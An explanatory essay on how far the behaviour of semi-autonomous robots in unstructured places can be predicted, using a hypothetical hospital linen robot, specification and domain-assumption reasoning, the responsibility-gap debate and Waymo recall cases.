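# How far the behaviour of semi-autonomous robots in unstructured places can be predicted, and why designers cannot fully anticipate it

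## Semi-autonomous robots and unstructured places

A semi-autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts by itself within a narrow job, while people set its goals and can step in. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, planetary rovers and the machines that rescue teams send into collapsed buildings. Most of them work in unstructured places, which nobody has arranged to suit the robot and whose contents and events nobody could list beforehand. Their designers therefore have to ask how much of a robot's behaviour they can know before it starts work, a question that the builders of older robots could mostly ignore.

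The older robots are the arms that weld and assemble in factories. In a car plant, such an arm works behind a fence. Car bodies arrive at the same spot in the same position, and nobody walks in while the arm moves. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use the assembly-plant robot to distinguish automation from autonomy. They call this robot automated, even if its software is clever, because people strictly control what it can encounter and engineers can therefore predict all aspects of its behaviour, including its decisions. An autonomous system, in their sense, makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in a complex and unpredictable environment. They note that autonomy has no universal definition.

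"All aspects" is slightly too strong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a welding robot's exact motor commands may not appear in any plan, because the robot corrects its motion by feedback as it goes. The designers can still predict which weld comes next and where the torch will be, within a small tolerance, because they design the workplace together with the robot. The predictability therefore depends on the fence and the conveyor as much as on the arm.

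Robots that work in unstructured places, such as streets and disaster sites, will meet new situations and unusual combinations of tasks and constraints. Gammelli and colleagues hold that designers cannot list all of these in advance or rely on a person to resolve each one, so the robot has to work out some responses for itself. That autonomy is the reason for building the robot, but it also makes the system's behaviour harder to predict, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report with case studies ranging from mine inspection to hospital triage.

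### A robot that carries linen

One example of a semi-autonomous robot is a wheeled cabinet that carries clean linen from a hospital's basement laundry to the wards and brings dirty linen back. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. On its way it encounters patients pushing drip stands, trolleys left against the wall, floors wet from mopping, and lifts that it must share with beds and visitors.

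This robot is imaginary, but hospitals use very similar ones. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a survey of nursing robots, describes 25 transport robots called TUGs at the medical center of the University of California, San Francisco. They navigate by a stored floor plan, avoid obstacles and operate the lift doors over a wireless network. The delivery robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* is a little faster, at 2.0 metres per second. Staff load it with infusions and enter the destination on a screen, and it follows preprogrammed routes to the wards.

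A hospital is only partly unstructured. Its floors are level, its map rarely changes, and an engineer can connect the lifts to the robot, but its traffic is unstructured. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, a field test, reports that such robots must, among other things, anticipate and avoid collisions with moving people and deal with staff, patients and visitors in a way that these people understand. Experience from other settings may not apply to hospitals. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) notes in its design manual that most vehicles of this type work outside healthcare, and that new safety codes for them may not address the problems of hospital corridors.

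### Who decides what

A semi-autonomous robot shares control with people. A laundry worker loads the linen robot's cabinet and chooses the ward, while the robot sets its own speed and path from moment to moment. A nurse who sees that it is about to run into a problem can press a stop button, and a technician at a desk can look through its cameras and drive it out of a corner.

*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) explains that a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it replaces a person's direction about when and where to vacuum, not because it vacuums. By the same reasoning, the linen cart is autonomous because it takes over the porter's judgement about when to go, when to wait and which side of a trolley to pass, and its designers would like to predict what it will decide.

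Robots differ in which decisions they leave to a person. Under remote control, a person chooses each movement. Under supervised action, the robot carries out a task on its own while a person watches and steps in if needed. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), for example, describes ground robots on rough terrain that work towards objectives set by people and request input only when necessary. A fully autonomous robot would also find and choose its own tasks. Engineers can divide these decisions precisely, as with the robot arm for collecting lunar rocks in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026). The operator always chooses the rock, first looking at it to mark it as a candidate and then confirming the choice. Only then does the robot move, planning and performing the approach, grasp, transport and placement itself.

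One robot can also move between these arrangements within a day. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level control system for teams of exploring robots. At the driver level, the operator's commands move the robot directly. At the task level, the robot carries out a whole job, such as walking to a rock and measuring it. At the mission level, the robots choose among the open objectives themselves. The operator can move one robot or the whole team between levels at any time.

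The system was tested in a Swiss quarry in February, on snow and wet soil, with a single operator. Robots needed manual driving for 8.45% of mission time on average, but the figure ranged from 0.1% for one walking robot to 17.0% for another, whose software and network faults had kept it from running its autonomous program. A third robot needed 12.4%, mostly for fine positioning before measurements. A robot's "degree of autonomy" therefore depends partly on what happens during a particular mission. Despite the low average, driving, monitoring and troubleshooting took up 78.2% of the operator's time, partly because water damage had disabled the robot meant to spot rocks automatically.

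How fast people can intervene matters as much as whether they can. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, lets the operator pause or stop a mission at any time, and the robot may ask for confirmation when it detects a possible victim. Redirecting the robot in a way its current program does not support takes longer, because the operator must first halt the mission.

Suppose the technician needs ten seconds to notice an alert, open the camera view and understand the scene. A robot moving down a corridor at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time. If a child steps out of a doorway three metres ahead, the robot reaches the doorway in two seconds. The technician can help when the robot gets stuck, but the robot must make most safety-critical decisions itself because human help would come too late.

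The link to the operator can also fail. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* treats this as a central concern for unmanned aircraft, because an aircraft that loses its link could in the worst case become an "uncontrolled missile". It concludes that the aircraft needs onboard systems that can take over. A robot's fallback is what it does when it cannot continue safely. The linen robot's fallback might be to stop and sound a tone until someone comes. This is sensible in a wide corridor, but not in the doorway of an operating theatre, where the robot would block the way.

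### From sensing to acting

The robot repeats one cycle many times a second as it travels between the laundry and the ward. Gammelli and colleagues call this cycle See-Think-Act. One pass might go as follows.

The robot's laser scanner measures the distance to whatever surrounds it, its cameras take pictures, and counters on its wheels record how far they have turned. The robot combines these readings over time to estimate the state of the world: where it is on the floor plan, what objects are near, and how they are moving. It has to infer, for example, that a patient is walking towards it on the left, because none of the readings shows this directly. It then chooses an action, such as slowing down and passing the patient on the right. It turns this choice into a path and the path into wheel speeds, and a feedback controller corrects the wheels when the floor or the load pushes the robot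 off course. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and the cycle starts again.

In practice the steps run at the same time, as separate programs working at different speeds, each using the latest information available. For a small drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 30 updates a second for detecting objects, 10 for planning a path, 2 for the three-dimensional map and 200 for the controller that follows the path. At the same rates, the linen robot would travel 5 centimetres between rounds of object detection, 15 centimetres between plans and 75 centimetres between map updates. The robot therefore chooses what to do at any instant using information of several different ages.

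A robot's policy is the rule that connects what it senses to what it does. In the simplest notation, the policy is a function π that takes the estimated state x and gives the action u = π(x). Designers can write this rule by hand, often as a finite state machine, which is a list of modes such as "travelling", "waiting for lift" and "asking for help", with a condition for each change from one mode to another. For example, if something has blocked the path for 30 seconds, the robot changes from "travelling" to "asking for help". Anyone can read and check such a list. Gammelli and colleagues consider finite state machines best suited to places where the relevant situations are few and a designer can anticipate all of them, because the number of modes can multiply with every factor that affects the decision. Five yes-or-no facts (person ahead, floor wet, lift free, door open, battery low) give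 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

The other way is to let a computer derive the policy from data, either from recordings of people doing the job or from many trials in which it receives a reward for good results. The designers choose the data and the training method, and the resulting policy is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote. Many robots use both methods. In the Swiss quarry, a behaviour tree (a branching arrangement of conditions and actions that programmers lay out) coordinated how the walking robots chose and carried out tasks, while some of the robots used a learned policy to place their feet.

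### Putting the robot's behaviour in writing

A robot's operational design domain is the written list of conditions in which it is meant to work. The term comes from the car industry, and the definition that Leahy and colleagues cite covers such things as geography, time of day, environmental conditions and features of the road or traffic. The linen robot's domain might be the main building, on level and dry floors, from six in the morning to ten at night, at no more than 1.5 metres per second. A cleaner can take the robot outside this domain in under a minute by mopping the floor it is on, because the floor is then wet.

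A requirement is what people want to be true of the world when the robot works, for example that it hits nobody. A specification defines how the robot must respond to what it senses in order to meet the requirement. For the linen robot, a specification could be that it must stop within one second if the scanner reports an object less than 1.2 metres ahead. Braking steadily from 1.5 metres per second, the robot would roll another 75 centimetres and stop short of the object.

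The requirement is about people and the specification is about scanner readings, so linking them requires the assumptions that a person in the robot's way shows up in the scan and that the wheels grip the floor. Engineers call these domain assumptions. As Farrell and colleagues explain, many specifications take this form, with the system guaranteeing some things on the assumption that others hold.

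Leahy and colleagues use "requirement" more loosely, both for a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways and for the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian it sees. It helps to have two words because a robot can perfectly obey a rule about how to respond to what it senses, such as the stopping rule, and still miss a target for what happens in the world, such as the accident limit.

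Verification is checking that the robot meets its specification. An engineer might push boxes into the robot's path at measured distances and time how long it takes to stop. Validation is checking that meeting the specification gives people what they need in the real setting. It can be as simple as asking the people who work with the robot how they find it. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* includes this method among its techniques. The linen robot would pass verification but fail validation if it passed every braking test and then, in the morning rush, stood motionless in front of the lifts because somebody was always within 1.2 metres of it, while a queue of beds built up behind.

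The robot's designers could easily have stated its top speed and stopping rule before its first day. The hour it spent in front of the lifts follows from the same stopping rule, but the documents that came with the robot probably don't mention it.

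## What it means to predict a robot's behaviour

The designer states the linen robot's top speed, and the porter warns that it will get stuck at the lifts this morning. Both are predicting its behaviour, but they are making different kinds of claim.

An exact prediction gives the action the robot will take in a given situation, for example slowing down and passing the patient with the drip stand on the right. A predicted limit is something the robot will never do, or will always do, under stated conditions, for example never going faster than 1.5 metres per second on a level, dry floor. A predicted rate is how often a kind of outcome will occur over many runs, such as one trip in fifty ending with a call to the technician.

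These predictions need different knowledge. Anyone who has the robot's policy π and its estimate of the situation x can work out the action u = π(x). But they can't say on Monday what the robot will do at 9.14 on Tuesday unless they also know x at 9.14, including where every patient and trolley will be. Predicting a limit avoids this problem because the limit covers every x within the stated conditions. If the last piece of software before the motors caps the speed, the cap applies whatever is in the corridor. Predicting a rate requires a record of many trips and some reason to think that the next ones will be similar.

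A robot can therefore be predictable in one sense and not in another. At 40 trips a day and one call in fifty trips, the technician should expect 0.8 calls a day, but she doesn't know which trips will go wrong. If the trips are independent, about 45% of days (0.98^40) will pass without a call. At the lifts, by contrast, anyone who has read the stopping rule knows exactly what the robot does when somebody stands within 1.2 metres of it, but nobody had worked out how often that would happen on a weekday morning.

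Designers do not usually want an exact prediction of everything a robot will do. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), point out that nobody can, or needs to, predict every action a driverless car takes on a journey. The passenger wants to know whether the car will arrive safely, and the designers leave the car to find the actions that get it there.

### Who is predicting, and from what

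Calling a robot "predictable" means little without specifying who is predicting its behaviour. The designer of a hospital linen robot has its program and can replay a recorded trip line by line, but may never have seen the ward. A porter who has never seen the program has watched the robot stall at the lifts every morning for a month. A visitor who meets it at a corner has neither the program nor the porter's experience, and has about two seconds to guess which side it will take.

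*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) argues that algorithms that take over social functions should be predictable to the people they govern. It compares this with courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how judges will interpret them. In the hospital, a light showing which side the robot is about to take would help the visitor a great deal, though the designer would learn nothing new from it.

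Zhou and colleagues build the forecaster into their definition. In its simplest form, for an outcome that either succeeds (v = 1) or fails (v = 0), their measure of unpredictability is

Q = min E[(f(x) − v)²],

where x is what the forecaster knows, f(x) is the probability of success that the forecaster gives, and E is the average over many cases. The minimum runs over all the forecasting methods f that the forecaster can afford, in computing power, data and time. A Q of zero means that the best affordable method is always right.

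Suppose two linen robots each fail on 10 trips in 100. One fails on exactly the ten trips it makes during visiting hours, and the other fails at times that fit no pattern. A forecaster who knows the time of each trip gets a Q of 0 for the first robot. For the second, no forecaster can do better than to give every trip a 0.9 chance of success, which makes Q 0.09. A forecaster who doesn't know the time of day gets 0.09 for both. Both robots fail equally often, but the laundry can use the first safely by keeping it in the basement during visiting hours. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with six imaginary driverless cars that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can tell in advance which trips to avoid.

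Two further terms come from the debate over military AI. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate its individual actions. If the linen robot completes 98% of its trips in its first year, as it did in its trials, it is technically predictable even if the nurses never know which way round a trolley it will go. If it moves to an older building with sloping floors and its success rate drops to 80%, it has become technically unpredictable, although the nurses may by then have learned to anticipate its movements. Such drops are a common worry, and Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* notes that military AI systems often behave predictably in simulated operations but then produce unexpected results in the field.

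### Four things that are easily confused with predictability

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix C* (2026), part of a policy framework, describes a "more predictable" system in this way and adds that its behaviour is stable and well understood. But a deterministic program is not always predictable. Suppose the linen robot finds both sides of a corridor free and picks one from a pseudo-random sequence, a fixed calculation whose results look like coin tosses. The calculation starts from the exact microsecond at which a porter switched the robot on. Even the program's designers would guess the side correctly only half the time, although the program is fully deterministic. Determinism also does little to make the robot predictable in a hospital, because the laser scanner hardly ever returns exactly the same readings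 twice.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, explains that a forecaster who could use any computable method could predict a deterministic system perfectly, but that finding the right method may take more computation than anyone has. For some questions about programs, there is no general method of finding the answer.

Predictability is also distinct from reliability. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. A linen robot that takes every load to the ward next to the one requested never succeeds, but staff can predict exactly where it will go. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that sorts complaints into five departments and always chooses a wrong one. One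 can be certain that it will be wrong without knowing which of the four wrong departments it will choose.

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), asks that AI do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. A robot can meet either demand without the other. If it halts at the same polished steel door on every trip, the porters can predict the halt even though nobody knows the cause. Engineers may be able to explain from the log how a robot tangled its wheels in the ribbon of a helium balloon, even though they would never have expected it.

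A robot can be predictable without being safe, for example if it always pushes through swing doors at full speed. A foam toy that wanders at random can't hurt anyone, even though its movements are unpredictable.

### A chess program and a building full of gas

Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's best-known example of a machine whose makers could predict its behaviour in only one sense. Its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many. Even if they could, the program would have played only as well as they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had to let the program search for its own moves, so they could not predict how it would answer a particular attack on its king. But they had justified confidence that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

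That confidence was a fairly loose prediction of rates, since Deep Blue lost one of the six games. The programmers could also predict a limit, because a program that generates only legal moves will never move a rook diagonally. They could even have made exact predictions by giving a second copy of the machine the same position and search time. They had no faster method, but the copy would have worked reasonably well because the board and a few facts, such as whose turn it is, contain everything that matters to the game.

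Deep Blue's programmers based their confidence about winning on the fixed rules of chess and the practice games as much as on the quality of the program's search. The program had an exact record of the position, its moves were always carried out as intended, and the programmers could test it on as many games as they liked under the same rules as the match. A robot that searches a building after a gas leak has none of these advantages. Its sensors may mistake a coat for a person, its wheels may spin on debris, and its floor plan may show a corridor that is now blocked. Its designers also have no set of gas-filled test buildings that are known to resemble the next one, so they cannot have the same confidence in how it will perform.

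Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, uses the example of several robots searching a building for victims to describe what she calls severe uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge that is difficult to express even as a probability. The robots communicate with one another and send the rescue team a map of the victims' locations. The team can use either very slow robots with long-range sensors and communication or faster robots with short-range sensors and communication. Schiaffonati holds that nobody can currently tell which configuration is better before sending the robots in, because no framework exists for predicting their performance.

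Predicting which of two robots will search faster requires knowing the layout of the building, as an example with invented numbers shows. A robot that moves at speed s and sees a distance r to either side searches 2rs square metres per second. Suppose a slow robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and sees 10 metres, while a fast one moves at 1 metre per second and sees 4 metres. In an open hall, the slow robot searches 10 square metres per second and the fast one searches 8. In a building divided into small rooms, where walls cut off the view at 3 metres, the slow robot searches 3 square metres per second and the fast one searches 6.

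If the team knew the probability p that the building was mostly open, it would face ordinary risk and could still choose sensibly. The slow robots would search 10p + 3(1 − p) square metres per second on average and the fast ones 8p + 6(1 − p), so the slow robots would be better whenever p was above 0.6. The uncertainty becomes severe when the team has no good grounds for any value of p, for example because nobody knows which walls are still standing. The real problem is harder because the team would also need to know how far radio signals carry through the damaged walls and how often a robot will get stuck.

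### Learning by trying

Schiaffonati proposes changing what roboticists mean by an experiment. In a traditional experiment, a scientist tests a theory, controls the conditions from the start and tries to remain independent of the thing under study. In what she calls an explorative experiment, engineers test whether a machine does its job. They usually built the machine themselves, often have no theory for predicting what it will do, and gain control over the conditions only gradually, by putting the machine into its real surroundings and finding out which conditions matter.

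Schiaffonati gives an example from research on place recognition, in which a robot has to recognise somewhere it has been before. Researchers found by experiment that some neural networks trained to classify whole scenes did this better than networks trained to recognise objects. She argues that nobody could have predicted this result without running the experiments.

Because such experiments can hurt people, she adopts conditions from an existing ethical framework for new technologies. Engineers should first learn what they can in laboratories and then introduce the robot step by step, perhaps in small buildings without victims before larger ones with victims. They should monitor it throughout, be able to stop it (she suggests a large red button) and limit the damage it can do, for example by covering it in soft material. They should also be ready to change the design, since a flying robot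 may suit the building better than a wheeled one. A hospital could follow the same plan by running the linen robot at night in one corridor, with a porter walking behind, before using it during the morning rush.

This is sensible advice, but Schiaffonati herself says that even designers find it very difficult to foresee how a robot will perform in settings only slightly different from those in which they tested it. If so, success in three small buildings is only weak evidence that the robot will succeed in the fourth. The engineers still need some argument for why the next place is similar to those they have tried. Designers who test their own machines may also be too easily convinced that the machines work.

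### Is the unpredictability intrinsic?

Schiaffonati accepts that all complex computer programs are unpredictable to some extent, but she calls the unpredictability of AI systems "somehow intrinsic" because they can be more complex than ordinary programs and are designed for largely unknown environments. She also says that the difficulty of modelling everything a robot will meet does not come only from a lack of technological knowledge.

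Missing knowledge accounts for some of this difficulty, but possibly not all of it. With an up-to-date plan of the gas-filled building, the rescue team could compare the two configurations, and a better simulator would let it do so in minutes. Schiaffonati gives this explanation some support, saying that the choice is impossible "at the moment" and mentioning early work on predicting how robots will perform in places they have not yet visited. Leahy and colleagues also emphasise epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, and call it a major challenge for verifying autonomous systems. But in the same passage they say that modelling unknown aspects of the environment is "inherently impossible".

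Zhou and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no further knowledge would remove. They treat most of the variation in a full forecast of the robot's surroundings as effectively aleatoric, including how other cars and pedestrians will move. They are more hopeful about predicting whether the robot will succeed, and call this "potentially predictable".

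The designer of the linen robot has to finish the work months before a particular visitor decides to stop and tie a shoelace, and no amount of research will reveal that decision in time, so it hardly matters to the designer whether a pedestrian's next step is truly random. If the designer could list all such events beforehand, the hospital would no longer be an unstructured place and the robot would need much less autonomy. Some unpredictability is therefore intrinsic to working in an unstructured place. It doesn't come from the robot itself, since the same machine in a fenced corridor with no people would give its designer few surprises. This unpredictability mainly affects predictions of exact behaviour and of rates, while the robot's speed limit stays the same whatever the visitor does.

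### Foreseeable harm and the responsibility gap

A designer can foresee a type of failure without predicting any instance of it. Suppose a hospital linen robot has a one in 10,000 chance of bumping into someone on each trip. At 40 trips a day, it makes 14,600 trips a year, so the manufacturer should expect about 1.5 bumps per robot per year. Nobody can predict which patient will be hit or in which corridor, but the manufacturer can fit every robot with a soft bumper to reduce the harm.

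This difference matters for legal liability. Zhou and colleagues explain that liability for damage caused by AI applies when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. In their view, the test should be whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers predicted. A manufacturer could not then defend itself by saying it had not foreseen a problem it never looked for.

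Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn while they work can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which requires knowing the particular facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator answers for using it as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
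3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
5. For a growing number of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

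Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs, and that moral practice and the law will have to deal with the gap. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will approach the best possible in the long run, but could not have predicted this one.

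The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from being unable to predict to having no control, which works only if control requires exact prediction. The lift's manufacturer could have added a rule, outside the part that learns, giving priority to any call still waiting after five minutes. As long as the lift was in working order, that rule would have prevented most half-hour waits, whatever the lift had learned. The manufacturer could also have known that long waits would sometimes occur. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote because a figure such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But people don't usually require a guarantee before they assign blame. They blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he could not have known which child would run into the road, because he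 knew about the danger and could have slowed down.

Matthias could answer that responsibility for a particular outcome requires knowledge of the particular facts, but the manufacturer knew the facts of its own actions, which were designing the lift, selling it and deciding what to warn buyers about. *responsibility gaps-A*, a set of teaching notes, makes a similar point about an army commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knowing that it could commit a war crime. The commander does not control what the weapon does next, but the decision to deploy it makes him at least partly responsible. Matthias accepts in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point", although for most victims it would be the main one.

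The reply does not remove every case. Matthias imagines a learning rover on Mars that judges the ground from its own experience and falls into a hole. If its designers tested it properly and the hole looked like safe ground, perhaps nobody is to blame. But he says the same about a rover that a technician loses in a sandstorm while driving it by remote control, so an accident can be blameless even if the machine does not learn. Learning adds the possibility of a harmful habit that no diligent designer would have thought of and no built-in limit prevents. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, also start from the limits on predicting robots that learn, and discuss how people should assign responsibility and liability given those limits.

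The size of the gap therefore depends on how much a diligent designer could have foreseen. The linen robot's hour in front of the lifts falls well outside the gap, because anyone who had read the stopping rule and then stood in the lift lobby at eight in the morning could have foreseen it.

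## Why a specification leaves behaviour open

The linen robot's stopping rule was short and clear, and the robot obeyed it, yet it stood in front of the lifts for an hour. Zave and Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, a paper on how to write down what software is for, give a relation that helps to explain such surprises. Let R be the requirement, S the specification and K the domain assumptions. The designers' reasoning is complete when

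K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. In their account, S may mention only what the machine can sense and control.

By that standard, the stopping rule needs rewording. The robot controls its brakes but not the floor, which partly determines whether it stops within one second. A strict specification would therefore define when the robot must brake and leave the stopping distance to the assumptions.

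### Never strike a person

Suppose the requirement is that the robot never strikes a person. The specification has two parts. The robot never drives faster than 1.5 metres per second, and it brakes fully for as long as its scanner reports an object less than 1.2 metres ahead. To get from there to the requirement, the designers need at least four assumptions:

1. Anyone in the robot's path appears in the scan at the right distance.
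2. On the hospital's floors, full braking from top speed stops the robot in one second.
3. People are already in the path when the robot is 1.2 metres away, and they do not walk towards it.
4. The robot can strike only people who are in front of it.

If all four assumptions hold, the robot will meet the requirement. It starts braking 1.2 metres from the person and stops 45 centimetres away, and it has no other way of hitting anyone under the fourth assumption.

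Suppose a patient is sitting in a wheelchair with one leg in plaster, sticking straight out half a metre above the floor. The scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor, so it misses the leg and detects the front wheels of the chair, 60 centimetres behind the patient's heel. The first assumption is therefore false. When the wheels are 1.2 metres away, the heel is only 60 centimetres away, and the robot hits it at about 0.7 metres per second.

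The second fails when a cleaner mops the corridor. If the wet floor reduces the robot's braking deceleration from 1.5 to 0.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs almost 1.9 metres to stop. It is still moving at 0.9 metres per second when it hits a person standing 1.2 metres away.

A visitor who reads her phone while walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second breaks the third assumption. She and the robot collide about half a second after it starts braking, while it is still moving at 0.7 metres per second. By the same calculation, the rule protects only people who approach at less than 0.45 metres per second, which is a very slow shuffle.

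The fourth fails when the robot turns on the spot to enter a ward and a back corner of the cabinet swings into a nurse crouching beside it. The braking rule does not apply because nothing is ahead of the robot.

In all four accidents, the robot does what the specification requires, so checking it against the specification would reveal no fault. The designers knew about the second assumption, since they limited the robot's operational design domain to dry floors. But they may never have noticed or written down the fourth, in which case they would not have checked it.

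### The argument, and how far it goes

These accidents suggest a general argument about why designers cannot fully anticipate what a robot will do:

1. Designers predict what a robot will bring about by reasoning from its specification together with their domain assumptions.
2. In an unstructured place, some of the assumptions they need are false, and others are missing from their list.
3. Where that happens, the specification either does not cover the situation or requires an act that defeats its purpose.
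4. The designers therefore do not anticipate the robot's behaviour there.

The second premise is true of most useful robots. Nobody can list everything in a hospital, but the premise also depends on how much the specification requires of the robot's surroundings. A foam robot that moves at 5 centimetres per second could meet the requirement "never injure anyone" with hardly any assumptions about floors or visitors, but it would take more than half an hour to cover 100 metres of corridor. Designers who want a robot to be quick, strong or useful in a crowd usually have to assume more.

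The third premise needs the word "sometimes", because a rule can give the right result by luck. A robot that brakes for a reflection in a polished door may happen to stop just before a child runs out through the door.

The conclusion also treats two kinds of surprise as one. On the wet floor, the designers know that the robot brakes but are wrong about what happens next. When the cabinet turns, they may not even know what the robot does. The specification has no rule for people beside the robot, so how the program turns the wheels depends on details that nobody chose with a crouching nurse in mind. The speed limit still holds in both cases, because it doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions.

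### An officer out of sight

A missing assumption appears to have caused a crash involving Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's summary of the company's recall filing 26E087, dates the crash to 8 May 2026. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a driverless car stopped when one of them signalled to it. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer.

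Companies must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One of Waymo's reports, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces, probably describes the same collision, although the public version omits the day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 10.01 in the morning. The Waymo car stopped, then went ahead once the cross traffic had cleared. It was moving at 8 miles per hour when it collided with a car that one of the officers had directed into the junction. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars needed towing. Waymo does not mention a blocked view in the report, but does record that its car was within its operational design domain, so the list of permitted conditions had not kept the car away from a junction under police control.

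A rule such as "stay stopped while an officer is signalling stop" would produce this behaviour. Human drivers follow a slightly different rule: once an officer has signalled stop, they stay stopped until an officer lets them go. The two rules have the same effect while the officer is in view, so a thousand encounters with clearly visible officers would not show which one a car was following. The first rule works only if an officer whose order still stands remains visible. A passing lorry can hide the officer, and if the junction then appears clear, the car's ordinary rules would require it to go.

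### Words without sharp edges

Even true assumptions do not settle what a robot should do if the words in its requirement are vague. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases, surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases where they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules their open texture and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are therefore partly undecided. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have not yet considered how much quiet they would give up so that a child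 can ride an electric toy car.

"Never strike a person" has the same problem. The designers have to decide whether a soft bumper that brushes a sleeve has struck someone, and whether a drip stand counts as part of the patient connected to it, since knocking it over could pull out the needle. A design team could easily fail to discuss either question.

A court can wait until somebody rides into the park and then decide what "vehicle" means, but a robot's program has to classify each borderline case on the spot. Suppose the linen robot has to give people more room than objects and uses a camera to tell them apart. Its image-recognition program gives each thing in view a score between 0 and 1, and the robot treats anything above 0.5 as a person. A life-size cardboard nurse advertising hand-washing might score 0.93, and a patient in a wheelchair under a blanket 0.45. The threshold defines "person"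 exactly, but the designers set it without seeing which people it would leave out, and nobody decided that it should include the cardboard nurse and exclude the patient.

They could avoid the word. The stopping rule does this by applying to any object less than 1.2 metres ahead. This is safer, but the robot also brakes for curtains and helium balloons.

Road law contains many such words. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A programmer might picture a car coming up behind the bus or meeting it head-on. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after a media report about a car that approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right and drove past in front of it. NHTSA treated this as a failure to stop and remain stopped.

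### Two rules about school buses

Two rules can each be clear and sensible and still conflict. The hospital might require the linen robot to brake whenever something is within 1.2 metres, and also to clear any fire door within 20 seconds. The robot can obey both rules until it is in a fire doorway with people standing on both sides. Zave and Jackson ask designers to prove that the specification and the assumptions together entail the requirement, and also that they are consistent with each other. The second proof is needed because any statement follows from a contradiction. A contradictory specification would entail every requirement, including "never strike a person", but no machine could carry it out.

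A conflict of this kind led to Waymo's recall of December 2025. The company explained the fault to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had to stop for school buses with flashing lights, but they also had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Sometimes, while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

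Earlier versions of the software had the feature for priority vehicles without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to register the car as blocking a bus when it was not. An engineer could therefore have read both rules, imagined a stopped school bus and still missed the conflict, because it appeared only when a third part of the program wrongly predicted what the bus would do.

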